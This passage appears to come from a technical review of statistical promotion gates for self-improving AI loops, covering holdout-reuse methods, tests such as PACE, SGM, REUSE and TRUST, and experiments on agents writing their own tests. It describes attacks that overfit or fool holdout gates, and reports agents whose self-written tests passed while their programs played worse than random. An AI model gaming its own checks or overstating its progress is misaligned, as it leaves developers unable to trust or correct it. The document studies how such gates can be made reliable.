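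The developer could avoid reuse by splitting the 1,000 tasks into twenty sets of 50 and testing each candidate on a different set. But the bound for each candidate would then be 19 points, twice the bound for 20 one-bit verdicts from the full set.

These figures are worst cases, and most proposers will do much less damage. But the majority vote comes fairly close to the worst case using only one bit about each sheet, whether it scored above or below 50%. For 1,000 such bits and 10,000 questions, the bound is 19 points, and the majority vote achieves 10. One-bit feedback is therefore not safe in itself. The risk also depends on how many verdicts are given and how predictable they are.

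### The Generic Holdout

Verdicts reveal least when almost all of them are the same. Nakkiran and Błasiok build on this with the Generic Holdout, which tells the proposer only whether a candidate passed and stops after a small number of passes. Suppose the proposer may test up to k candidates and must stop once r have passed, and each test passes a worthless candidate with probability at most p. The chance that any worthless candidate passes is then at most

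kʳ × p.

The proof counts histories again. Since nearly every answer is "fail", only the positions of the few passes distinguish one history from another.

With 100 candidates and one pass, keeping the overall risk below 5% requires a p of 0.0005. This is the standard correction for 100 tests planned in advance, so choosing candidates adaptively doesn't require a smaller p in this case. With three passes, p must be 0.00000005. If the comparison between candidate and incumbent has a standard error of one point, the candidate needs a measured lead of about 3.3 points with one pass and 5.3 points with three.

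Thresholdout stops answering once too many candidates have overfit the training set, and the number of such candidates it can handle grows at most with the square of the holdout's size. The Generic Holdout can reject a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the holdout's size, because each rejection reveals so little. The drawback is that the proposer never learns how close a rejected candidate came to passing. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout to estimate how good an accepted candidate is.

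The method suits a search for one or two clear improvements better than a loop that promotes dozens of candidates. Each additional pass multiplies the bound by k, so a long-running loop would soon need implausibly large gains or new tasks.

### The Ladder

Contestants in a public competition expect a score, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to give them one while revealing little else. The host chooses a step size, say 5 points, and keeps a published best score. If a new submission beats that score on the holdout by more than the step, the host publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the host shows the old score again, and the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than the step.

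With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions arrive. To describe the whole history, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. Blum and Hardt count these histories and use the same kind of bound as above. A larger step reveals less but makes the published score coarser, and with the best compromise the error is of the order of

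(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now hardly matters. With 10,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to a million increases this expression by about 13%, whereas √(k/n) increases more than thirtyfold. However, halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

A good step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step from the data. A submission must beat the current best by one standard error of the difference between them, measured on the same cases. This is equivalent to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. They call it a heuristic because contestants adapt to earlier results and the host runs the test many times without correcting for the repetition.

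They attacked this version with random submissions on 4,000 labels. The attack took a majority vote of only the submissions that had improved the published score, because the others had revealed almost nothing. Each success makes the next one harder, so very few submissions succeed. The vote's published score was no further from its true score than would be expected for the luckiest random submission. Kaggle's ordinary method, which publishes every score, gave the attacker a much better score than it deserved.

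The lock-in that Hu and Tang describe has a similar effect when a greedy gate keeps the incumbent's old score. If 1,000 equally good, independent candidates arrive one after another, on average only seven or eight will set a new record. If the gate rescored the incumbent on fresh tasks each time, about half would beat it.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality through the Ladder. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does not distort an accurate ranking, but it can't show how much the Ladder would help in a competition with serious overfitting.

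The Ladder gets weaker if one contestant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents that share their results would cause the same problem if each had its own published best score. A single best score for the whole team would avoid it.

### The shaky ladder

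In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a way around the Ladder's main defence. The plain majority-vote attack soon stalls because random guesses stop beating the published best score. A contestant who already knows the answers to some easy questions can keep getting feedback by answering most of them wrong at first, then correcting a few more with each submission, so that the next random guess about the hard questions has a fair chance of beating the published best.

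Hardt's remedy, the shaky ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduces the worst-case error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many labels instead of eight. Hardt also proves that a method that publishes nearly exact holdout scores at each improvement can't do better than n^(−1/3). Nobody knows whether another method could match the ordinary rate of n^(−1/2).

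In Hardt's simulations, adding noise three times as large as the chance deviation of a single random guess removed most of the gain from the majority attack. In the example with 10,000 questions, 1.5 points of noise would lower the final vote's score from 60% to about 53%. The same noise would often cause a gate to give the wrong result for a real gain of one point. Later experiments with research agents used a one-bit form of the Ladder, which removes information instead of adding noise.

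### A limit on efficient methods

No practical method can accurately answer an unlimited number of adaptive questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider questions about what share of a population has some property. A candidate's true success rate is one such share. They prove that no computationally efficient algorithm with n samples can accurately answer about n³ adaptively chosen questions in every case. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which nearly matches what adding noise can achieve.

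Hardt and Ullman's proof describes an analyst who reconstructs the hidden sample. In each round, the analyst asks about n² questions and identifies one item in the sample from the answers. The questions come from a fingerprinting code, a tool developed for watermarking digital content. After nearly n rounds, the analyst knows almost the whole sample and can easily find a question whose answer on the sample is far from its answer on the population.

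The limit applies only to adaptive questions. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the host can answer exponentially many of them from one sample. The proof also works only for data with many attributes. If there are few possible kinds of case, the host can estimate how common each kind is from a large sample and use those estimates to answer any question.

Few improvement loops will come near this limit. For a selection set of 1,000 tasks, n² is a million, and the proof assumes an adversarial analyst who knows the true distribution of the data. The result matters more for designing a gate, because it rules out a general method that returns an accurate score for every candidate indefinitely. The Ladder avoids the limit by tracking only the best score so far, and the Generic Holdout avoids it by giving no scores.

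### What the theorems assume

All the guarantees assume that the holdout tasks are independent random draws from the population the developer cares about. If all the tasks come from one code repository, a small error bound applies to that repository but may not apply to any other. Related tasks also reduce the holdout's effective size. If 1,000 tasks consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, the bound for 20 accept-or-reject verdicts rises from 9.4 points to about 30.

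The theorems also assume the scoring is correct. They limit the gap between a measured score and the same checker's average over the whole population. If Wahi's faulty import program had made the same error throughout the population, even a very large holdout would still have shown a gain from deleting the tax rules.

Finally, the counting argument works only if the proposer learns about the holdout solely through the feedback the developer counted. After twenty verdicts, the proposer has received much more than 20 bits of information if the agent can read the test logs, if the developer studies failed holdout tasks before adjusting the proposer's prompt, or if the underlying model saw the benchmark's answers during training.

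## Promotion tests with a stated error rate

Several gates from 2025 and 2026 treat each promotion as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and the gate promotes the candidate only if its results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The developer sets this threshold in advance.

The resulting error rate can apply to one decision, a whole run or the promotions as a group. PACE limits the chance that any one worthless candidate passes. SGM and REUSE limit the chance that a run contains any false promotion. TRUST limits the share of promotions that do unacceptable harm, so a long run may contain a few such promotions.

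### Testing by betting

When two versions attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks, the tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which version is better. Suppose the results differ on 40 tasks. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning each of these is at most one half. Its chance of winning at least 26 is then at most 4.0%, while its chance of winning at least 25 could be as high as 7.7%. An ordinary test at the 5% level therefore requires at least 26 wins.

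The developer has to fix the number of tasks before running this test. Someone who checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will get far more than 5% false positives. E-values avoid this problem by measuring evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at even odds that the candidate will win the next task on which the versions differ. If the candidate is no better, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's average wealth can't rise above 1. So at most 5% of such gamblers ever reach 20, because if more did and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. A wealth of 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level no matter when the betting stops.

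*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. Each bet is half of the current wealth, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight wins, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the gate uses all 40 differing tasks, the candidate needs 28 wins, compared with 26 in a test that can't stop early.

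The size of the bet also matters. If each bet stakes half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the differing tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its wealth tends to shrink, so extra tasks hardly improve its chance of promotion.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, mostly with school maths problems. The selection set had 40 problems, and each promotion was audited on another 120. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The greedy gate made about three promotions per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain in the audit. PACE made one promotion per run, which removed the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gates ended 57 points above the start. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the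 greedy gate 54, but the greedy gate's results varied so much over five runs that ZayxShawn does not claim a higher average for PACE. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE, so the experiment is evidence for testing candidates but weaker evidence that betting helps. When a milder bad instruction left only about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 and the greedy gate 18.

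In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' outputs were partly random. The greedy gate made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and the audit labelled 72 to 100% of them false. Under this gate, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the largest lost none. PACE averaged less than one promotion per run and stayed within a point of its starting accuracy. A gate that rejected everything would have done just as well in this experiment.

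PACE's 5% error rate applies to each candidate, so the expected number of false promotions can grow with the length of the run. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of adaptive reuse to experiments, because the proof covers a candidate fixed before the gate uses the tasks.

### One error budget for the run

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SGM, that replaces the proof with a statistical test. The proposer can screen candidates on development data any number of times. Promising candidates then go through a confirmation test, and each confirmation test uses part of a single error budget.

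One of their schedules gives the k-th confirmation test an error rate of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where δ is the budget for the whole run. If δ is 5%, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts, so the chance of even one false promotion is at most 5%. In betting terms, the wealth a candidate needs rises from 40 to 120 and then to 2,200. Failed and interrupted tests also count, because otherwise a developer could restart the loop to get a fresh budget.

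Later candidates need much more evidence to pass, and this affects weak improvements most. Wu and colleagues calculate the chance of passing for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons when the gate can make at most 512 of them. With their version of the betting test, the candidate passes 24% of the time if it is tested first and 4.6% of the time if it is tested tenth. Even the best possible test with the same error rate would pass the tenth candidate less than 15% of the time.

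Their simulations compare SGM with a gate that tests every candidate at the 5% level. In one set of 2,000-run simulations, some candidates were better than the incumbent, some equal and some worse. A false promotion occurred in about 0.2% of runs with SGM and in 3 to 4% with the simpler gate. But SGM ended with lower performance in all four settings, and in the two with the weakest improvements it made about a quarter as much progress as the simpler gate. Nearly all the false promotions it avoided involved candidates exactly as good as the incumbent, so avoiding them brought no benefit.

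SGM compared more favorably with a gate that had no confirmation test. In a simulation about choosing settings for numerical integration, a gate that used only eight tasks made a harmful promotion in 76.5% of runs. SGM made none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5% level achieved the same results with slightly fewer evaluations. Under a stricter definition of success, the eight-task gate made no harmful promotions either, and SGM's extra tests brought no benefit.

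Evidence from real learning systems is thin. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the loop propose lower values for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The first candidate won 3,941 of the 4,895 comparisons on which the classifiers differed, and SGM promoted it. The second won 401 and lost 405, and SGM rejected it, although it had looked slightly better on the development set. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. In a later revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier results as certified improvements, because the error bounds in the original graphs do not support them.

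SGM's guarantee requires each confirmation test to be valid given everything that happened before it. Fresh tasks meet this requirement. If a developer has only a fixed pool of tasks, the gate can draw a new random sample from it for each test. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, so a candidate that had memorised the answers would count as a true improvement.

### How REUSE accounts for a fixed selection set

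Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for a selection set that stays fixed throughout the run. Its guarantee covers population performance and requires a selection set drawn independently of the development data, the starting system and the proposer's random choices. The proposer must also learn nothing from the selection set except which candidate, if any, the gate promoted in each round.

Under these conditions, the gate can correct for adaptive reuse by counting the possible promotion histories, as in the description-length bound, and dividing its error budget among them.

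In each round, the proposer writes K candidates, and the gate compares each with the incumbent by a paired sign test. Let M be the number of tasks on which the two versions differ and n₊ the number that the candidate wins. The p-value is the chance of at least n₊ heads in M fair coin tosses:

π(n₊, M) = Pr(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊).

If t is the round and p the number of earlier promotions, each candidate gets an error budget of

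δ = α·w_t·v_p / (C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1)).

Here α is the error rate for the whole run. The weight w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) divides the budget among rounds, and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divides it among the possible numbers of earlier promotions. The p promotions could have happened in C(t−1, p) sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives C(t−1, p)·K^p possible histories. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. When the budgets are summed over every round, history and candidate, the factors in the denominator cancel and the total is at most α.

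A fraction of each δ, one half in the main experiment, goes to the sign test. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The rest of δ goes to a lower confidence bound on that gain, and the sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total improvement.

For example, with 40 differing tasks, α = 0.05 and K = 8, both weights are ½ in round 1, so δ is 0.05 × ¼ / 8, or 0.0016. The sign test gets half of that, 0.0008. The chance of 31 or more heads in 40 fair coin flips is 0.0003, and of 30 or more is 0.0011, so a candidate needs 31 wins. In round 10 after two promotions, the weights are 1/110 and 1/12, and there are 36 ways to place the promotions among the nine earlier rounds. Multiplying α by both weights and dividing by 36 and by 8³ gives δ, and the sign test's half is about one in a billion, so a candidate needs 38 wins.

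| Test | Wins needed out of 40 | Lead if the selection set has 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 26 | 6 points |
| REUSE, round 1 | 31 | 11 points |
| REUSE, round 10, no earlier promotions | 34 | 14 points |
| REUSE, round 10, one earlier promotion | 37 | 17 points |
| REUSE, round 10, two earlier promotions | 38 | 18 points |

Past promotions raise the requirement faster than rejected rounds do. By round 200, after three promotions, even 40 wins out of 40 would not be enough.

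A larger selection set makes smaller gains detectable. Suppose two versions differ on a tenth of all tasks. By Sun and colleagues' approximation, a selection set of 2,000 tasks can reliably detect gains as small as about 2.7 points in round 1 and about 4.5 points in round 10 after two promotions. With 10,000 tasks, these figures fall to 1.2 and 2.0 points.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues describe a proposer that combines each small real improvement with a worthless random feature. It chooses the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the feature happens to do well on the selection set. After enough promotions, the proposer puts all the lucky features into a final candidate with a large measured lead but no true gain. To stop this attack, a gate of this general type must require evidence that grows with the number of promotions at least about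 as fast as REUSE's requirement does. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle what every pass-or-fail gate needs.

### The Covertype experiment

In their classifier-tuning experiment, Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other gates on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from land features such as elevation and soil. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model proposed up to eight changes per round to the settings of a standard classifier. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with 30 runs for each size of selection set. The experimenters measured true gains on 50,000 other examples that no gate could use.

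The simplest alternative, best-of-K, is the greedy gate. Four others use the same promotion rule but search differently, in the style of the self-improving coding agents SICA and DGM and the program-search system AlphaEvolve (the models for "elite" and "niche-elite"). The PACE-style gate gives each candidate an ordinary paired test at the 5% level, without betting. The Bonferroni-style gate divides 5% equally among the 1,600 possible candidates in a run. Each table cell gives the figure for 2,000 selection examples, then the figure for 10,000.

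| Gate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain (points) | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 | 0.43 / 0.15 |
| SICA-style | 12.3 / 12.5 | 72 / 62 | 6.36 / 6.56 | 0.34 / 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 6.4 / 7.2 | 34 / 18 | 3.89 / 4.03 | 0.06 / 0.01 |
| Elite | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 | 6.72 / 6.85 | 0.47 / 0.16 |
| Niche-elite | 12.3 / 12.4 | 71 / 44 | 6.46 / 6.37 | 0.40 / 0.13 |
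| PACE-style | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

REUSE made no false promotions and hardly overstated its final gain. Best-of-K made many false promotions but still finished level with REUSE, because the worst one lost only 0.89 points and later promotions made up for the losses. With the larger selection set, the PACE-style gate also finished level with REUSE and made only three false promotions in 30 runs. On this task, a developer who cared only about the final system would have had little reason to choose REUSE, but there would have been more reason to choose it if they needed to trust the log of improvements or deployed every promoted version.

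The systems compared also differ in more than their promotion rules. Only REUSE's proposer kept a draft, improved it on the 20,000 development examples, and submitted it to the gate when it was clearly ahead on those examples. In a follow-up with the same settings, REUSE ran about four tests on the selection set per run, which avoids most of the increase in required wins that comes with a long history. If the proposer submits one candidate at a time and the gate counts only actual tests, the fourth test after two promotions requires 33 wins out of 40.

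When Sun and colleagues removed the draft and tested the best development candidate in every round, the gate made 30 promotions in 30 runs at the smaller size, compared with 97 for the main version. At the larger size it made 100, compared with about 177. None were false, so the guarantee held without the draft.

Part of REUSE's final gain may also come from its draft, which could have helped the search by collecting several changes before the gate tested them. The other gates had no comparable way to do this. At the smaller size, four of REUSE's 30 runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run of any other gate gained more than 7.5. REUSE's other 26 runs averaged about 6.5 points, less than best-of-K's average.

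Another experiment better isolates the effect of the promotion test. Sun and colleagues reduced the development set to 500 examples and submitted any draft that was ahead on it, so that more poor candidates reached the test. Over ten runs with 10,000 selection examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain and made 47 promotions, none of them false. A version that promoted every submitted draft made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The final gains of the two versions did not differ significantly.

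The certified minimum is also much lower than the measured gain. In the ten follow-up runs with 2,000 selection examples, REUSE certified an average improvement of 0.74 points, while the gain measured on other data was 6.4 points.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to agents. The proposer could change only a classifier's settings, which left it little room to memorise selection examples, whereas an agent that writes free text or code has more. Agent benchmarks often have a few hundred tasks, and at that size REUSE would accept only very large gains. The rival methods are also Sun and colleagues' own approximations of published ones, adapted to a task the originals were not designed for.

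### Any error or the share of errors

If a gate limits the chance of any false promotion, a run with one error and 50 good promotions counts as a failure. This makes sense if a single bad version could do lasting damage. In a long loop where later rounds can repair mistakes, a developer may prefer to limit the share of promotions that are bad. Statisticians have long made the same choice when testing thousands of hypotheses at once. They call the chance of any error the family-wise error rate, and the expected share of errors among the positive results the false discovery rate.

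TRUST, the gate that Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose, controls the share. Their false evolution rate is

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of promotions in a run and F is the number that lower population performance by at least a tolerated loss ε. The gate keeps this rate at or below a budget q. The rate is an average over possible runs, so an individual run can have a much higher share of bad promotions. It also counts every bad promotion equally, whether it costs 11 points or 40.

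TRUST uses a betting test, and the wealth a candidate needs for promotion falls as promotions accumulate. With R earlier promotions, the error rate for the next test is R + 1 times the budget allocated to it. In a run of 30 rounds with a 30% budget spread evenly, each round gets one percentage point, so the first candidate needs a wealth of 100. After three promotions, the next candidate needs only 25, because one error among four promotions adds only a quarter to the share of errors. Under REUSE, each promotion instead makes the next one harder.

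The gate can also divide the budget unevenly. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the history, and assigns more of the budget to changes that look promising. If the model judges poorly, it can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee, because the gate fixes the error rate before it receives the new results. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this model and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than its uncertainty.

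The tolerated loss makes candidates much easier to promote. In the main trials, ε was 10 points, so a candidate had to show only that it was not at least 10 points worse than the incumbent. The test converts each difference in score, which lies between −1 and 1, to a value Y between 0 and 1. A tie gives 0.5, and an average loss of 10 points gives 0.45. Each task then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

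1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the size of the bet and u is 0.45 before any correction for reuse. A tie is above 0.45, so even ties increase the wealth. With a bet of one half, a candidate that tied with the incumbent on every task would reach a wealth of 100 after 86 tasks.

With these settings, the theorem guarantees that on average at most 30% of promotions lose 10 points or more. It doesn't limit promotions that lose 9 points, and these losses can accumulate, as can the small losses that a relative floor allows. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the share of promotions in their trials that bring no improvement, which is a stricter measure.

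TRUST corrects for reused tasks by raising u. The increase is a constant, β, multiplied by the share of the remaining tasks that earlier rounds have already used. In the main trials β was 0.01, so u rises from 0.45 to 0.46 once earlier rounds have used every task. Promotion then requires evidence that the candidate loses less than 8 points, instead of less than 10.

The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough. Gao and colleagues assume that reusing a task raises an unacceptable candidate's expected result on it to at most β above the limit, and they give no way to estimate β from data. Their β corresponds to 2 points of score. Hu and Tang measured a gap of 1 to 5 points with 256 selection tasks. Part of that gap was luck in picking a winner, but it still gives little assurance that 2 points are always enough. REUSE avoids this assumption by restricting feedback, whereas TRUST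 lets the proposer learn from earlier validation results.

### TRUST against other gates

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), DROP (simple calculations about a passage) and APPS (programming problems). Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash revised their own reasoning steps, memory and workflow for 30 rounds. Each benchmark had 200 validation tasks for the gate and 300 test tasks. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last two columns give the share of promotions that did not improve the test score.

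| Benchmark and model | Greedy gain (points) | PACE gain (points) | TRUST gain (points) | Non-improving, greedy | Non-improving, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 44.7% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 35.3% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 37.4% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 41.1% | 0% |
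| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 50.4% | 6.7% |

The share of non-improving promotions, averaged over the six settings, was 45.59% with the greedy gate and 2.78% with TRUST. The averages and their standard errors imply that all of TRUST's non-improving promotions came from two of its 30 runs. PACE had a lower share, about 1.1%, but smaller gains than TRUST in every setting. The greedy gate's share probably overstates the harm, because a change with no real effect will lower the measured score on a 300-task test about half the time.

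The greedy gate ended with a higher score than TRUST in two settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and by 1.5 points on APPS with Qwen. Gao and colleagues exclude the greedy gate when they mark the best results in their table, because more than 30% of its promotions brought no improvement. The DROP difference is less than twice its standard error, but the APPS difference is clear. Over all six settings, TRUST gained an average of 24.8 points and the greedy gate 23.6.

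At the worst point in a run, performance under the greedy gate was an average of 5.0 points below an earlier peak, compared with less than 0.1 points under TRUST. But TRUST accepted only 11 to 21% of the candidates that improved on the incumbent, while the greedy gate accepted 38 to 60%. If good candidates are common, a gate that accepts most real improvements can still make net progress despite some bad promotions.

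TRUST's results also depend on its settings. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, removing the correction for reused tasks raised the share of non-improving promotions from 10% to 23%, and tripling the correction lowered it to zero. The final gain without the correction was 11.0 points, close to the 11.6 with the default.

Gao and colleagues ran two variants of SGM with different formulas for the error bound, and both accepted almost nothing. One made no promotions in 30 runs, and the other made three. By a rough calculation, with 200 tasks and an error rate of 2.5% for the first test, the second variant's bound requires a measured lead of about 19 points. If the tasks are pass-or-fail and the versions being compared differ on 40 of them, an exact sign test with the same error rate requires 27 wins, a lead of 7 points. Much of the second variant's strictness therefore comes from its loose bound, not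 from the shared budget. Wu and colleagues use an exact paired test for their own image classifier.

SGM and PACE also applied a stricter standard than TRUST. Both require evidence that the candidate is better than the incumbent, while TRUST required only evidence that it was less than 10 points worse. TRUST's higher gains may be due as much to that tolerance as to controlling the share of errors, and Gao and colleagues did not give the other gates the same tolerance.

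## Experiments on what the agent may write and see

A promotion test depends on the results that go into it. In the trials of PACE, REUSE and TRUST, the experimenters supplied the tasks and the checker, but many self-improving agents also write their own tests, because nobody can update a full specification after every edit. Two studies from 2026 changed what agents could write and see. Agents that wrote their own tests in one study often ended up with useless programs, while agents that worked against a fixed hidden test in the other hardly overfit.

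### Agents that write their own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each run starts with a weak program and a set of tests, and lasts ten rounds. In each round, the agent sees its current program, its tests and their output, and any earlier verdicts on its changes. It can then edit the program and the tests. The tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests that pass.

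A hidden evaluation measures true performance. The final program plays 30 full games, six for each of five random seeds, and the result is its average score. These games behave a little differently from the ones the agent expects; for example, a game may repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Neither the agent nor the gate ever receives the results.

Seven models each played five games with no gate, and all 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. Yet 15 of the 35 final programs scored below a random player. Six of those were Pong programs that lost every point, for a score of −21, barely worse than the random player's −20.7. Most of the other nine fell further below the random player. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, had a perfect self-score but a true score of 0, while random play gets about 68.

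Some agents never found a working program, and others found one but later overwrote it. In one run on the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Nearly all of its own tests passed throughout the run.

This can happen without intent to cheat, because a program and its tests can share a mistake. If both are written for a ball that moves two pixels per frame, the tests will pass even if the ball in the real game moves three.

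### Six ways to accept a change

Guo and colleagues compared six conditions:

- **None:** every change takes effect.
- **Monotone:** the agent may make its tests stricter but not weaker.
- **Discriminative:** the program must beat a trivial baseline on a check that the agent writes.
- **Endo-gate:** the agent's own tests decide whether to accept a change, and the system restores the old program and tests after a rejection.
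- **SEAL:** a sealed audit decides, and the system again restores the old program and tests after a rejection.
- **Leaky-anchor:** the same as SEAL, except that the agent also learns the audit scores.

SEAL stands for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. Its sealed audit is a fixed set of games that the agent can neither read nor change, separate from the games in the final evaluation. If b is the incumbent's average audit score and c is the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

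c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

The slack is the larger of a fixed amount, δ_min, and a share ρ of the incumbent's score. With a δ_min of 1 point and a ρ of 10%, a candidate needs 18 points if the incumbent has 20, and 4 points if the incumbent has 5. This relative floor on the main score doesn't require any improvement, so small losses can accumulate over many promotions. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its change.

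The table gives true scores on Breakout. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by half the difference between the best and worst run. For comparison, a random player scores 1.7 and a human 30.5.

| Model | None | Monotone | Discriminative | Endo-gate | SEAL | Leaky-anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
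| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |

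Averaged over the six models, programs scored 21.5 with SEAL and 9.1 with no gate. The monotone and discriminative rules did slightly worse than no gate, at 7.3 and 6.1. Neither rule compares the new program with the old one. An agent can satisfy the monotone rule by adding strict tests of situations that rarely occur in the real game. It can satisfy the discriminative rule by beating a very weak baseline with a program that is worse than the old program.

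Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five models and left DeepSeek's unchanged. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to the visible score becoming a new target. Doubao's average fell the most, from 35.1 to 12.7, but its best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart. The published figures imply that its worst SEAL run scored at most about 18 and its best run with revealed scores at least about 18. Three runs that vary this much can't establish the size of the effect. Excluding Doubao, the average across the other five models was 18.8 with hidden scores and 15.9 with revealed ones.

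The audit gave a better average than no gate for five of the six models, even with its scores revealed. Over ten rounds, having an external audit seems to have helped more than keeping its scores secret.

### The same number of proposals

The number of proposals varied between conditions in the main experiment, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on Breakout, with four models and equal numbers of proposals.

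| Condition | Final true score | Loss from the best point in the run | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Endo-gate | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Agents in all three conditions found programs of similar quality at some point, but those without a gate later lost much of their gains. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that SEAL works by preventing losses.

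But the agent's own tests prevented nearly as much loss as the sealed audit. Restoring the old version after a rejection accounted for 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, and the audit added the other 1.5. DeepSeek did slightly better with its own tests (16.4) than with the sealed audit (16.2). These results support an external audit less strongly than the main table does, where the endo-gate did no better on average than no gate for the five models that finished.

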